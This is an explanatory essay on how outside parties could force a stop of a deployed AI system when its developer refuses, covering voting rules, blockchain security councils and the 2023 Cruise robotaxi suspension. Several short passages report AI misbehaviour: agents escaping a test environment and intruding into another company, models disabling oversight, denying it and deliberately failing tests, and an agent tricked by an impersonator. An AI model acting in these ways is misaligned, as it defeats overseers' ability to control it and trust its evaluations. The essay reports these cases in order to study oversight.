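# Suspending a deployed AI system when its developer will not: who can force a stop, and how

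## What it takes to stop an AI system against its developer's wishes

Most advanced AI systems are offered as a service. The company that built the system, its developer, keeps the trained model on servers it owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can normally shut the whole system down whenever it likes. A regulator, a court, a customer, the owner of the servers or a member of the developer's own board may want the system stopped when the developer does not. Each would need a stopping power, meaning a legal or contractual right to order the system stopped, and a trigger, meaning the event or finding required before that right can be used. Each would also need a practical way to stop the system, because the right to order a stop does not provide one.

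Politicians and journalists often call that last part a "kill switch", which is misleading. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that there is no single plug to pull, because although a company can turn off individual servers, the strongest systems run across many machines at once.

### Who holds which part

A clothing retailer might rent an AI agent to handle returns and reorder stock. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as email or a payment account, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. The developer runs the model. The retailer is the deployer, an organisation that uses someone else's AI in its own work. A small program connects the retailer to the model by passing along customers' messages and carrying out the actions specified in the model's output. This program runs on the servers of a cloud company,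 the host.

In this arrangement, the model only requests a refund, and the program, which holds the keys to the payment account, issues it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, emphasizes this division because the program is ordinary software, and ordinary measures will stop it whatever the model produces.

So the retailer can stop its own agent by revoking its access, but this may have to be done by hand. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, describes the kill switch in its own agent product as manual. An administrator must disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues access tokens, and no policy violation or odd behaviour triggers these steps. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but the same developer's agents at other retailers keep running.

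The developer can stop inference (running the model to produce outputs) for this retailer or for everyone. The retailer's program would keep running and may still have a few instructions to carry out. The host can shut down the servers that run the program, but the retailer can restart it elsewhere. An electricity company could cut power to the building, but this would also disrupt service for the host's other customers and might destroy logs that investigators need. Perez counts six points at which someone could intervene, none of which would reverse a refund already paid or a supplier order already sent.

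Hosts are attractive to regulators because there are few of them, but they have limited information about what their customers are running. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that hosts could refuse to run an unlicensed model or disable one that behaves like a computer worm. From billing records and basic hardware data, a host can probably tell training from inference and measure how much computing a customer uses. It cannot check finer details, such as what data went into training, without access to the customer's code and data. The host of the retailer's agent could therefore shut it down easily, but would struggle to know that it should. Several leading developers also own their data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the companies that do, so a host asked to overrule one of these developers would have to overrule itself or a close partner.

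All of this assumes that the developer has kept control of the model. Once anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copies can run on machines that neither the developer nor the host controls, and such restrictions become largely unenforceable.

### What "stopping" can mean

A suspension is a temporary stop, for all users or some, that someone can later lift. For example, a developer might cut off a retailer for a week while it repairs a fault. Withdrawal keeps a system from going to anyone new, but a retailer that already has the system may go on using it. Recall also applies to those who already have the system, and the European Union's AI Act defines it to include "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. Elsewhere the word has come to be used more loosely. When the American road-safety regulator recalled about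 two million Teslas in December 2023 over their Autosteer feature, the cars received a software update with extra driver alerts and restrictions, and all of them stayed on the road.

Replacement means moving users to an earlier version, another model or a manual backup, which for the retailer might be staff with telephones. An earlier version may have the same fault as the model it replaces. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes an imagined case in which a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power, and the developer declines to bring back any earlier model until it has checked whether the older ones would do the same. The substitute may also be too weak for the job. An older model that can take in less text at once will fail on the retailer's longer prompts.

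That paper describes a range of restrictions, of which full shutdown is the most severe. A developer can also ban particular users, cap the number of requests, filter outputs, prohibit high-stakes uses, or cut off everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. But a partial stop requires sorting users, which a developer may be unable to do. In June 2026, the American government ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everybody.

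### Refusing, and not knowing

A developer refuses when it does not stop the system, and it can do so in at least four ways.

A developer may dispute the danger, but if it leaves the system running while it argues, it has refused to stop, however good its argument. Anthropic complied with an order in June 2026 before disputing it. It then argued that the safety bypass behind the order was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do comparable things.

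The developer may agree in principle to stop the system but delay by asking for one more test or time to warn customers. The faster the system does harm, the more this delay matters. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. If an AI system failed that fast, agreeing to stop it the next morning would have the same effect as refusing.

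The developer may deny that the authority has jurisdiction, usually because the company or its servers are abroad. This objection can be made in good faith, and courts have ruled differently on it in disputes with search engines. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order for Google to remove results worldwide, while the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal in a separate case.

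A developer may also defy a valid order. Outright defiance is probably rare among large companies with assets to seize, but Perez describes a subtler form in the US litigation between Epic Games and Apple. A court ordered Apple to allow links to outside payment pages. Apple allowed them, but charged a commission on the purchases, limited where the links could appear and added a warning screen that the judge found was designed to put users off. The judge held Apple in contempt and an appeal court agreed, but the US Supreme Court has since agreed to consider whether a company can be in contempt for violating the spirit of an order that does not mention the conduct at issue. A developer ordered to "stop the agent" could similarly halt the named product and leave the same model running under another name.

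A developer may also fail to stop its system because it does not know what the system is doing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only days later. Until then, an order or a fine would not have helped, because nobody knew whom to address.

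The two conditions can be hard to tell apart. Perez cites experiments in which models disabled the mechanisms overseeing them and denied it when asked, and others in which models deliberately failed tests of their abilities. A developer relying on such tests could sincerely say that its system is safe. The experiments used contrived situations, and the models often suspected they were being tested, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is.

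### Why a developer might say no

Some refusals to stop a system are reasonable, because evidence of danger is often thin when a stop would do the most good. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, also have no long accident record to judge that evidence against. O'Brien and colleagues describe how this makes alarm thresholds hard to set. If the threshold is too low, staff learn to ignore warnings or withdraw a model unnecessarily, and if it is too high, the developer misses a real emergency.

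Stopping an AI system also hurts people. A shutdown breaks the products that other companies have built on the model, which in some industries could cause deaths or serious economic damage. The retailer in our example would lose a few days of refunds, but a hospital could lose much more. Courts sometimes side with the party that wants to keep operating. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

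Developers also have commercial reasons not to stop a system. They lose revenue during the outage, and customers who switch to a rival may never return. Service contracts can guarantee a minimum uptime, which presses the developer to restart early unless the contract makes an exception for emergencies. A cautious company also can't be sure its competitors would stop too, so it may bear the cost of stopping while they take its customers. These pressures grow as more customers come to depend on the system. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, as O'Brien and colleagues note, but hardly anyone depended on either by then.

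When a developer says that the evidence for suspending its system is weak, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the doubt is honest or self-interested. Either way, the developer ran most of the tests. This is a reason to let someone else decide whether to suspend the system, though that decision may also be wrong.

### Three routes past a refusal

A regulator or court can compel the developer to stop the system, backing the order with fines or findings of contempt. This route acts on the one party able to switch the model off for every customer, and a court can test the evidence in the process. But the developer still carries out the stop, so it can delay or comply only partly. Even under the kill-switch bill now before the US Congress, the company itself would disable the system, according to the German broadcaster DW.

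Checking that a developer has complied with an order is also hard. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models trained on pictures it had used without proper consent. The proof of deletion was the company's own sworn statement. Model weights can be copied quickly, and outsiders cannot easily confirm that every copy has been deleted.

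The authority can go around the developer and order hosts, network companies or power suppliers to cut off service. This needs no cooperation from the developer, and one order to a large host can reach many systems. But it can also harm other customers, and Heim and colleagues warn that activity will move to countries with looser oversight unless many governments adopt the same rules.

Stopping an AI system against its developer's wishes also works poorly if it relies on voluntary cooperation alone. The Conficker computer worm began to spread in November 2008, and antivirus firms, internet-address registries and service providers later worked together to contain it. One participant said afterwards that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would have quit.

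An AI system can be set up to run only while someone keeps renewing its authorisation. Some researchers propose building such a licence into the processors themselves. Because the system stops when the permission runs out, a developer gains nothing by stalling, arguing or ignoring requests. The weakness is that this method depends on whoever grants renewals and on what that body knows, and a late or mistaken decision can stop a harmless system. The mechanism must also be in place before the dispute begins.

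Treating a missing signal as a warning is older than computing. British railwaymen used to clip small explosive charges to the rail to warn a following train, and an 1898 rule book required drivers to treat the absence of a signal after the explosion as a danger signal.

### Four questions for any stopping regime

Perez argues that a stop is a legal and institutional practice as much as a device. He asks about four aspects of any arrangement for stopping a machine: technical affordances (what can be stopped, where, how fast, and with what harm to bystanders), interruption authority (who may order a stop, and against whose objection), epistemic triggers (what evidence is enough), and epistemic standing (whose knowledge counts in deciding that the evidence is there).

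Good answers to the four questions make a stop possible, but somebody still has to act. All four are easy to answer for an escalator: the red button stops the steps at once, anyone may press it, the hazard is in plain view, and no expertise is needed. Yet in February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston and lay caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes while riders passed him. Nobody pressed the button until a transit employee arrived, and the man died ten days later.

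Different parties control the parts of a deployed AI system, and the authority to stop it is also split. A retailer that uses the system may end its own use, the developer may end everyone's, the host may do what its contract allows, and a regulator may do what a statute allows, whether through one official or by a vote among several parties. The order to stop must also be genuine. In one documented case, an agent deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

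Evidence for a stop is hard to find when an agent drifts, because each refund looks sensible and only the month's total shows that the agent has begun to approve everything. The shop's staff will probably notice first, but they cannot inspect the model. In almost every AI law and standard that Perez surveyed, a stop would rest on knowledge that comes from the regulated company. Other industries have dealt with this gap between noticing a danger and understanding the system. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

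Someone must have the authority to end a stop, under stated restart conditions that specify what must be shown, and to whom, before the system runs again. Aviation has the clearest model. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of the second crash and before anyone had established the cause. It set no date for the aircraft's return, and lifted the ban in November 2020, once it had specified the corrections that every aircraft needed before it could fly.

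## How many parties must agree before a system is stopped

Anyone who decides alone whether to suspend an AI system will sometimes stop a safe one and sometimes leave a dangerous one running. If several parties share the decision, the balance between these two mistakes depends on how many of them have to agree.

Suppose a law gives five outside parties a joint say over stopping the retailer's refund agent: a regulator, an independent evaluator, the host, a body that represents deployers, and a university laboratory. The law could use a k-of-n rule, under which a stop takes effect when at least k of the n designated parties vote for it. A one-of-five rule would let any party stop the agent alone, three-of-five would require a majority, and five-of-five would require all of them to agree.

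### The arithmetic of a vote

If each party votes to stop with the same probability p, and no vote influences another, the chance that the rule produces a stop is:

P(stop) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j parties out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly j parties vote to stop, and the sum adds these chances for every j large enough to satisfy the rule.

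The calculation has to be done separately for dangerous and safe systems. Suppose each party recognises a real danger with probability 0.7 and raises a false alarm about a safe system with probability 0.05. All the inputs in this example are invented for illustration.

If any one of five parties can stop a system, the group misses a danger only if all five overlook it, which has a probability of 0.3^5, or 0.24%. But a safe system stays on only if none of them calls for a stop, which has a probability of 0.95^5, or 77.4%. The group therefore stops 22.6% of safe systems, although each party alone would stop only 5%.

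| Votes needed | Dangerous systems stopped | Safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.8% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 96.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 83.7% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 52.8% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 16.8% | 0.00003% |

Unanimity almost never stops a safe system, but it misses five dangers in six. A single member would do far better alone.

These rates apply to each review, so more frequent reviews make a false alarm more likely over time. If the five parties reviewed a safe system every month, and their mistakes were independent from month to month, a one-of-five rule would have about a 95% chance of stopping it at least once in a year. A three-of-five rule would have a 1.4% chance.

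Choosing between the rules requires judging how much worse it is to miss a dangerous system than to stop a safe one. If 1% of cases are dangerous, then 10,000 reviews contain 100 dangerous systems and 9,900 safe ones. One-of-five would stop about 16 more of the dangerous systems than three-of-five, but also about 2,228 more of the safe ones, or about 139 for each additional dangerous system. So one-of-five is better only when missing a dangerous system does more than about 139 times as much harm as stopping a safe one.

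Requiring two of the five parties to agree works better than requiring one or three when a missed danger is between about 16 and 711 times as bad as a needless stop. This is because a single vote to stop is weak evidence of danger when nearly all systems are safe. If exactly one party votes to stop, the odds are still 711 to 1 that the system is safe. With exactly two votes, those odds fall to 16 to 1, and with three, the odds are nearly 3 to 1 that the system is dangerous.

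A ratio of 711 would be hard to defend for a refund agent, but not for a system that might help someone make a biological weapon, where the case for letting any one party order a stop is much stronger.

### Hierarchies, polyarchies and acting alone

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) analyses the same trade-off in organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a polyarchy, any unit can approve a project by itself, so a project that one unit rejects may be accepted by another. In a hierarchy, every level must approve the project. If two evaluators would each independently approve a project with probability 0.6, a polyarchy accepts it 84% of the time and a hierarchy 36%. The polyarchy accepts more good projects but also more bad ones, so neither structure is better in general.

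*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) covers the cases between requiring one party to agree and requiring all of them. It jointly optimises a committee's size and the number of members who must agree, since each extra evaluator costs money. For AI systems that cost could be large, because each of the five parties would need access to the system and staff able to test it.

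Whether a stopping rule is a polyarchy or a hierarchy depends on which decision needs approval. A one-of-five rule, under which any one of five parties can stop the system, is a polyarchy for stops because one party's approval is enough. It is a hierarchy for operation because the system runs only while all five accept it. A legislature that sees operation as something that requires permission will probably find one-of-five natural, while one that sees a stop as interference with business will want a quorum.

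Another reason to distrust a stop by one party applies even if everyone means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members care only about the common good, and in which any member can undertake an initiative that affects all the others. If each acts on their own judgment, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should, because the person who acts is whoever judged it most favourably, and that person has probably overestimated its value. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with a parallel in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because every other bidder valued the item less.

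Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. According to the EA Forum's entry on the unilateralist's curse, a group can do this by adopting a decision procedure, talking before anyone acts, or expecting members to defer to one another. A k-of-n rule, which requires at least k of n parties to agree, is one such decision procedure.

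One critical reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that the 2016 paper concedes that the historical record does not support the principle. That is a serious objection to conformity as a general norm, which would also restrain lone dissenters who turn out to be right. It is a weaker objection to requiring a quorum for one narrow power, although it suggests that a party outvoted on a stop should stay free to publish its evidence.

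The unilateralist's curse also applies to developers. If several companies could each release the same kind of dangerous system, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. A law that required a quorum to stop a system while letting one company release it alone would guard against mistaken stops but not mistaken releases.

### When everyone reads the same report

The figures so far assume that the five parties make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that half the time all five rely on one shared report, so that when it is wrong, they are all wrong. The report is as accurate as a single party, with a 0.7 probability of identifying a real danger and a 0.05 probability of giving a false alarm.

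The three-of-five rule then stops about 2.6% of safe systems, up from 0.12%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the shared report (half of 5% is 2.5%). The rule catches 76.8% of dangers, down from 83.7%. The one-of-five rule's catch rate falls further, from 99.8% to 84.9%. If the parties always shared a report, every rule would perform like a single party, catching 70% of dangers and stopping 5% of safe systems.

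The break-even ratio stays at 139 because the rules give identical results whenever the report is shared, but the benefit of picking the right rule shrinks.

Five parties deciding whether to stop an AI system are likely to share the same errors, because the developer runs most of the tests and all five might be relying on its results. A model that deliberately failed one of those tests would mislead them all. Adding more parties would do little to prevent this. It would help more to give the existing five separate access to the system, commission a second evaluation that uses different methods, or let deployers report incidents without going through the developer.

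Discussion before a vote is harder to judge. If the laboratory has seen something that the regulator has not, talking improves both their decisions. But if the most confident member talks the others round, all five votes reflect one member's opinion. Members could record provisional votes beforehand, which would at least show how much the discussion changed them.

### The developer's veto

A party has a veto if it can prevent a stop by withholding consent. If the developer has a veto, the probability of a stop is the figure from the formula multiplied by the probability that the developer agrees. When the developer refuses, the probability of a stop is therefore zero under one-of-five, three-of-five or any other rule, even with better evidence or more voters.

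An ordinary vote gives the developer much less power to block a stop than a veto does. Suppose the developer holds one of the five seats and always votes against stopping. A three-of-five rule then requires three of the other four votes, and the group catches 65.2% of dangers, down from 83.7%. A one-of-five rule would still catch 99.2%. An ordinary seat amounts to a veto only under a five-of-five rule, because every member must vote to stop.

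If a stop requires votes from k of n members, any n − k + 1 members can block it by withholding theirs. Under a three-of-five rule, three members can block a stop, so a developer that chose or paid three of the five would have a veto even if no clause granted one.

The developer could also have a veto because of how the system runs. If only the developer can switch the model off, it may refuse even after a successful vote, so someone else, such as the host, must be able to switch it off and be bound by the vote. A developer that holds all the logs may be able to keep the other parties from seeing a reason to vote for a stop.

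The developer may deserve some special role, because it may know things that the voters do not, such as which hospital depends on the service. The voters can hear that evidence without letting the developer block the result, and in an emergency they could hear it soon after the stop.

### Different rules for stopping and restarting

Some designs let a few parties stop a system but require many to restart it. If a restart needs four of five votes, any two parties can keep the system off. On the invented figures, and if the parties judge the system afresh, the first restart vote would bring back 97.7% of safe systems and 3.1% of dangerous ones. A simple majority rule would bring back nearly all the safe systems, but also 16.3% of the dangerous ones.

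The weakness of this design is that voters may be too reluctant to restart a system. A member who votes to restart a system that then causes harm will get the blame, while few people will notice if a safe system stays off for an extra month. Absent members also count against a restart. Restart conditions written in advance make it harder for a member to oppose a restart without giving a reason.

Another design lets any one of the five parties order a short stop, perhaps for 72 hours, that lapses unless three of the five confirm it. This would still interrupt 22.6% of safe systems, but almost all of them would be running again after three days. However, if the parties voted at the end of the pause on what they knew at the start, 16% of dangerous systems would also resume.

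So the short stop is useful mainly as time to investigate. If three days with the logs raised each party's chance of recognising a danger from 0.7 to 0.9, a three-of-five rule would confirm 99.1% of the stops of dangerous systems. A developer could defeat this by withholding the logs until the fourth day, so the three days would need to start when the logs arrive. The rules would also need to prevent one party from ordering a new short stop each time the last one lapsed, because that party could then keep the system stopped indefinitely.

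Groups that govern software on blockchains, which are transaction ledgers kept jointly by many computers, have used some of these ideas. ENS DAO, an association of token holders that runs a naming service on the Ethereum blockchain, set up a security council in which any four of eight members could cancel a malicious proposal, but the council could not start anything. The proposal that created the council, written by alextnetto.eth (a pseudonym), set this power to expire after two years to avoid entrenching central control.

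The threshold of four was a compromise. ENS DAO reasoned that a higher threshold makes it harder to coordinate members, while a lower one leaves the organisation exposed if a few members are compromised. The successor council proposed by ENS DAO (2026) would raise the threshold to five of eight and add a way to remove members who exceed their mandate.

### Arbitrum's Security Council

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions and settles them on Ethereum, has a council with much wider powers. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* lets nine of the council's twelve members change the network's software immediately in a security emergency. Routine changes also need nine votes, but take effect only after a delay. The threshold for routine changes used to be lower, at seven of twelve according to an earlier Arbitrum DAO proposal.

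Token holders elect half the council each year. Because a vote needs nine of the twelve members to pass, any four can block it, so the constitution advises against electing more than three from any one organisation. If all three refused, the remaining nine would all have to agree.

The council can act quickly. On 13 October 2025 it completed an emergency upgrade about two hours after the first alert, according to its notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). A repair in May 2026 took 66 hours, though no funds were at risk. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) shows that the change was ready to sign at 18:10 and in force by 18:50. Collecting nine signatures therefore took at most forty minutes, and review and preparation took nearly all of the 66 hours.

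The council's best-known action was a fast freeze followed by a slow release. On 18 April 2026, thieves took about $293 million from a bridge (a service that moves assets between blockchains) belonging to a project called KelpDAO. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reported that the council, with information from law enforcement, froze some $71 million of it within three days. The council could not release the money by itself, because the notice that announced the freeze, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), required a further decision by Arbitrum's governance. The binding vote of token holders closed on 28 May, more than five weeks after the freeze.

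On 1 May, lawyers for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea served a restraining notice on the $71M in recovered Kelp ETH, arguing that North Korean hackers had stolen it. A federal judge in New York later allowed the Arbitrum DAO to vote on the funds and transfer them, but the restraint still applied once the recipient had the money, according to yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*. A similar case followed when thieves robbed the exchange Binance in October 2026. Arbitrum's council froze assets on 30 October, and token holders had until 4 December to vote on returning them. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* warned that court orders could delay delivery even if the vote passed.

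Most users who replied to the April notice approved of the freeze, but several complained that the council had published no criteria for using its power this way. The constitution reserves emergency action for "a true security emergency" and gives the example of a critical vulnerability in one of Arbitrum's own chains. The theft had begun in another project's bridge, and the nine members who approved the freeze also had to judge whether it qualified.

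A body governing an AI system would lack several of this council's advantages. The council's signatures change the software directly, so no company has to obey an order for a stop to take effect. Members can also inspect the code and transactions themselves instead of relying on a developer's test results. However, they still rely partly on the same sources. The Arbitrum Foundation raised the alarm in both the 2025 and May 2026 cases, and Arbitrum contributors prepared the change for the April freeze, which the council then checked.

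The harm from a mistaken stop also differs. Frozen money can sit in an account until a court or a vote releases it, at some cost to its owner, but a hospital that loses an AI service needs a substitute the same day. Proposed chips that would run only with several parties' permission would give an AI body something like the council's direct control. The European Union's scientific panel of AI experts, by contrast, can alert the regulator but cannot stop a system.

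## Cruise robotaxis in California, 2023: suspension by permit

On 24 October 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took about 150 driverless taxis off the streets of San Francisco by suspending Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. Cruise could not legally run driverless cars without those permits, and the DMV did not need any other agency's agreement to suspend them. Cruise, which General Motors had bought in 2016, was both developer and deployer, because it developed the driving software and ran the taxi service.

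In early August, according to CalMatters (2023), the state's Public Utilities Commission had allowed Cruise to charge for rides at all hours. A week later, the DMV had ordered the company to halve its fleet of 300 cars while the agency investigated several incidents, including a crash with a fire truck.

### The collision and the briefings

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Cruise later told federal regulators that its software had misclassified the crash as a side collision and so tried to move the car out of traffic.

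Most of what is known about the company's response comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with the utilities commission. An engineer described the dragging in Cruise's emergency chat channel at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees knew of it before the first briefing for officials. But early news stories had blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident, and executives were preoccupied with correcting them. The staff who briefed regulators planned to play a 45-second video from nine cameras and answer questions, but not to mention the dragging themselves.

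Cruise first met with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. The engineer showing the video paused it at the moment of impact and never resumed it, although Cruise sent NHTSA the full file within hours. At the DMV meeting an hour later, the internet connection faltered, and accounts of what the officials saw conflict. The DMV maintained that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and the California Highway Patrol, which also attended, agreed. Several Cruise employees believed that they had played the whole video, but one agreed with the DMV, and a search of the engineer's computer did not resolve the disagreement. Quinn Emanuel considered the dispute irrelevant because nobody from Cruise had explicitly told the DMV about the dragging.

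The utilities commission got only a phone call. Its analyst stated in a sworn declaration (California Public Utilities Commission, 2023) that the caller did not mention the dragging or offer a video. The caller recalled that he had offered one and she had declined.

City officials learned the most that day. The video played without trouble for staff from San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, who noticed the car moving again, asked about it and got a direct answer. But the city had no power to suspend the service. The DMV had that power but still did not know about the dragging.

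The DMV eventually heard about it from NHTSA. On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for the full footage. Three days later Cruise showed officials a different video, without the camera angles that most clearly captured the impact and the pullover. The officials insisted on the original, and Cruise uploaded it that day. The suspension came 11 days later and took effect immediately, but by then Cruise's cars had kept running for three weeks after the crash.

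### Who could stop the cars

The California DMV suspended two of Cruise's permits, one for commercial operation and one for driverless testing, each on different grounds. In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the DMV said it suspended the commercial permit because Cruise's vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation" and because the company had "misrepresented any information related to safety of the autonomous technology".

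In its order on the testing permit, the California DMV (2023) cited a rule against any act or omission that makes testing "an unreasonable risk to the public" and another that requires the department to suspend a permit immediately when public safety is at stake. The crash happened under the commercial permit, but the DMV reasoned that the test cars might behave the same way.

The DMV could suspend the permit without proving that another pedestrian would be hurt. It wrote only that the cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely in such incidents. Under the misrepresentation ground, misleading the regulator about safety is also reason enough to suspend the permit.

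The utilities commission licenses companies to carry passengers, so it could have ended the taxi rides on its own, but Cruise could still have driven empty cars under its DMV permits. It is unclear whether the commission made its own decision on 24 October. Its spokesperson told CalMatters that it had. But according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), issued that December, Cruise lost its authority to carry passengers in driverless cars as a result of the DMV's suspension. The commission could also suspend or revoke Cruise's passenger permit, even if the DMV lifted its suspension. Either state agency could therefore stop the taxi service, which could resume only if both allowed it.

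NHTSA has authority over safety defects nationwide, but it issues no operating permits. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall only after investigating and giving the manufacturer a chance to respond. It opened an investigation into Cruise on 16 October and had ordered nothing when the DMV acted. San Francisco could only petition, and in August its city attorney asked the utilities commission to pause its approval of all-hours service. His *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) again called on the commission to reverse the expansion.

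Having several regulators helped because officials could compare what Cruise had told each of them. The DMV learned about the dragging this way, and the utilities commission learned from the DMV on 11 October that a longer video existed. A single regulator might have taken longer to notice what Cruise had left out. But all of them depended on footage from Cruise's own cameras, so comparing accounts would not have helped if Cruise had withheld the full video from everyone.

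### Why refusing would not have worked

Cruise heard the evening before that a suspension was likely, and its executives tried to prevent it. On the morning of the 24th the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, phoned the DMV's director and asked for another way to resolve their differences. A colleague was to call a second official "to beg for 1 day of discussions". Cruise received the suspension order by email at 10:28 a.m.

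Once the DMV had suspended Cruise's permit, any commercial driverless trip was unlawful, and the police could impound the car. Cruise then had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. If Cruise had not needed a permit, the state would instead have had to show that the cars were dangerous, obtain an order and enforce it, and the cars could have kept driving in the meantime.

Cruise could still contest the suspensions by requesting a hearing. It had five days to request one on the commercial permit, which the DMV would have had to hold within 21 days of the request, and 60 days to request one on the testing permit. Neither request would have put the cars back on the road in the meantime, and they stayed parked while Cruise continued to dispute the DMV's account of the video. Cruise could hardly deny the state's jurisdiction over cars on San Francisco streets. The stop still depended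 on Cruise to park its own fleet, but defiance would have been easy to detect because anyone can see that a car has no driver.

The drawback is that a company suspended by mistake stays suspended until it can persuade the regulator to reverse the decision. The DMV suspended Cruise because its car had moved with someone underneath it and nobody from Cruise had mentioned this to the DMV. Cruise had a reasonable argument that the suspension was a mistake, since a human driver had caused the first collision and, by the company's own count, this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. Vogt made the point about the human driver to the DMV's director, but it does not explain why the car moved or why Cruise did not mention it.

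### Getting the permits back

According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the suspension had "no set time". The DMV would restore the permits once Cruise met its requirements "to the department's satisfaction". The DMV sent a list of questions with the order, and Cruise had to explain what caused the crash, show how it had tested any changes, and describe new procedures and training for incidents involving pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Cruise also had to explain why it had not initially shared the complete footage, and hand over everything it had given NHTSA.

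These conditions listed what Cruise had to submit but set no standard for judging it, which gave the DMV a lot of discretion. But the DMV left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in place, so the company could still collect evidence on real roads that its repairs worked.

California's permits did not apply in Arizona or Texas, where Cruise also operated. On 27 October the company told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations in all its markets to rebuild public trust. On 2 November it filed a recall covering 950 driving systems. The remedy was a software update that Cruise said would have kept the car stationary after the October crash. The company committed to installing the update before running any driverless car again.

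Cruise had a software fix within about a month of the crash, but the fix could not resolve the DMV's questions about the company's conduct, and the permits remained suspended. By late January 2024, 11 employees involved directly or indirectly in the briefings had left, and Cruise had announced it was cutting 24% of its workforce.

The fines came later and were small. In January 2024 Cruise offered to pay the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000. A judge at the commission asked why Cruise should not pay more, such as $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full details. Cruise agreed in June to pay that amount, $112,500, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. In September NHTSA announced a consent order over several incomplete crash reports, two of which had left out the dragging. The order required Cruise to pay $1.5 million and, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter,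 meet with the agency every quarter for at least two years.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence the federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under what Claims Journal (2024) described as a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors drop a charge if the company keeps to the terms. The three payments total about $2.1 million.

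This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier that the evidence did not show employees had tried to mislead regulators. Cruise was charged with giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that its report also does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The report draws on 88 interviews and more than 205,000 documents, so it is good evidence of who knew about the dragging and when, but weaker evidence of what they intended.

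When Cruise settled with the utilities commission in June 2024, its cars had been off California's roads since the suspension, according to The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*. That December, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, so the suspension was probably only one cause of that decision. The taxis never returned to San Francisco, so a suspension that the DMV could have lifted became permanent.

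### Permits for other software

Most AI services do not need a permit, so regulators have no permit to suspend. Legislatures have chosen not to require one, and they could change that. Some medical software already needs clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration before it can be sold.

A legislature could require a permit for each frontier model. Suspending that permit would make it unlawful to run the model for anyone. Cruise's passengers could take another taxi, but a regulator would probably hesitate to suspend the permit for a model that a hospital relied on.

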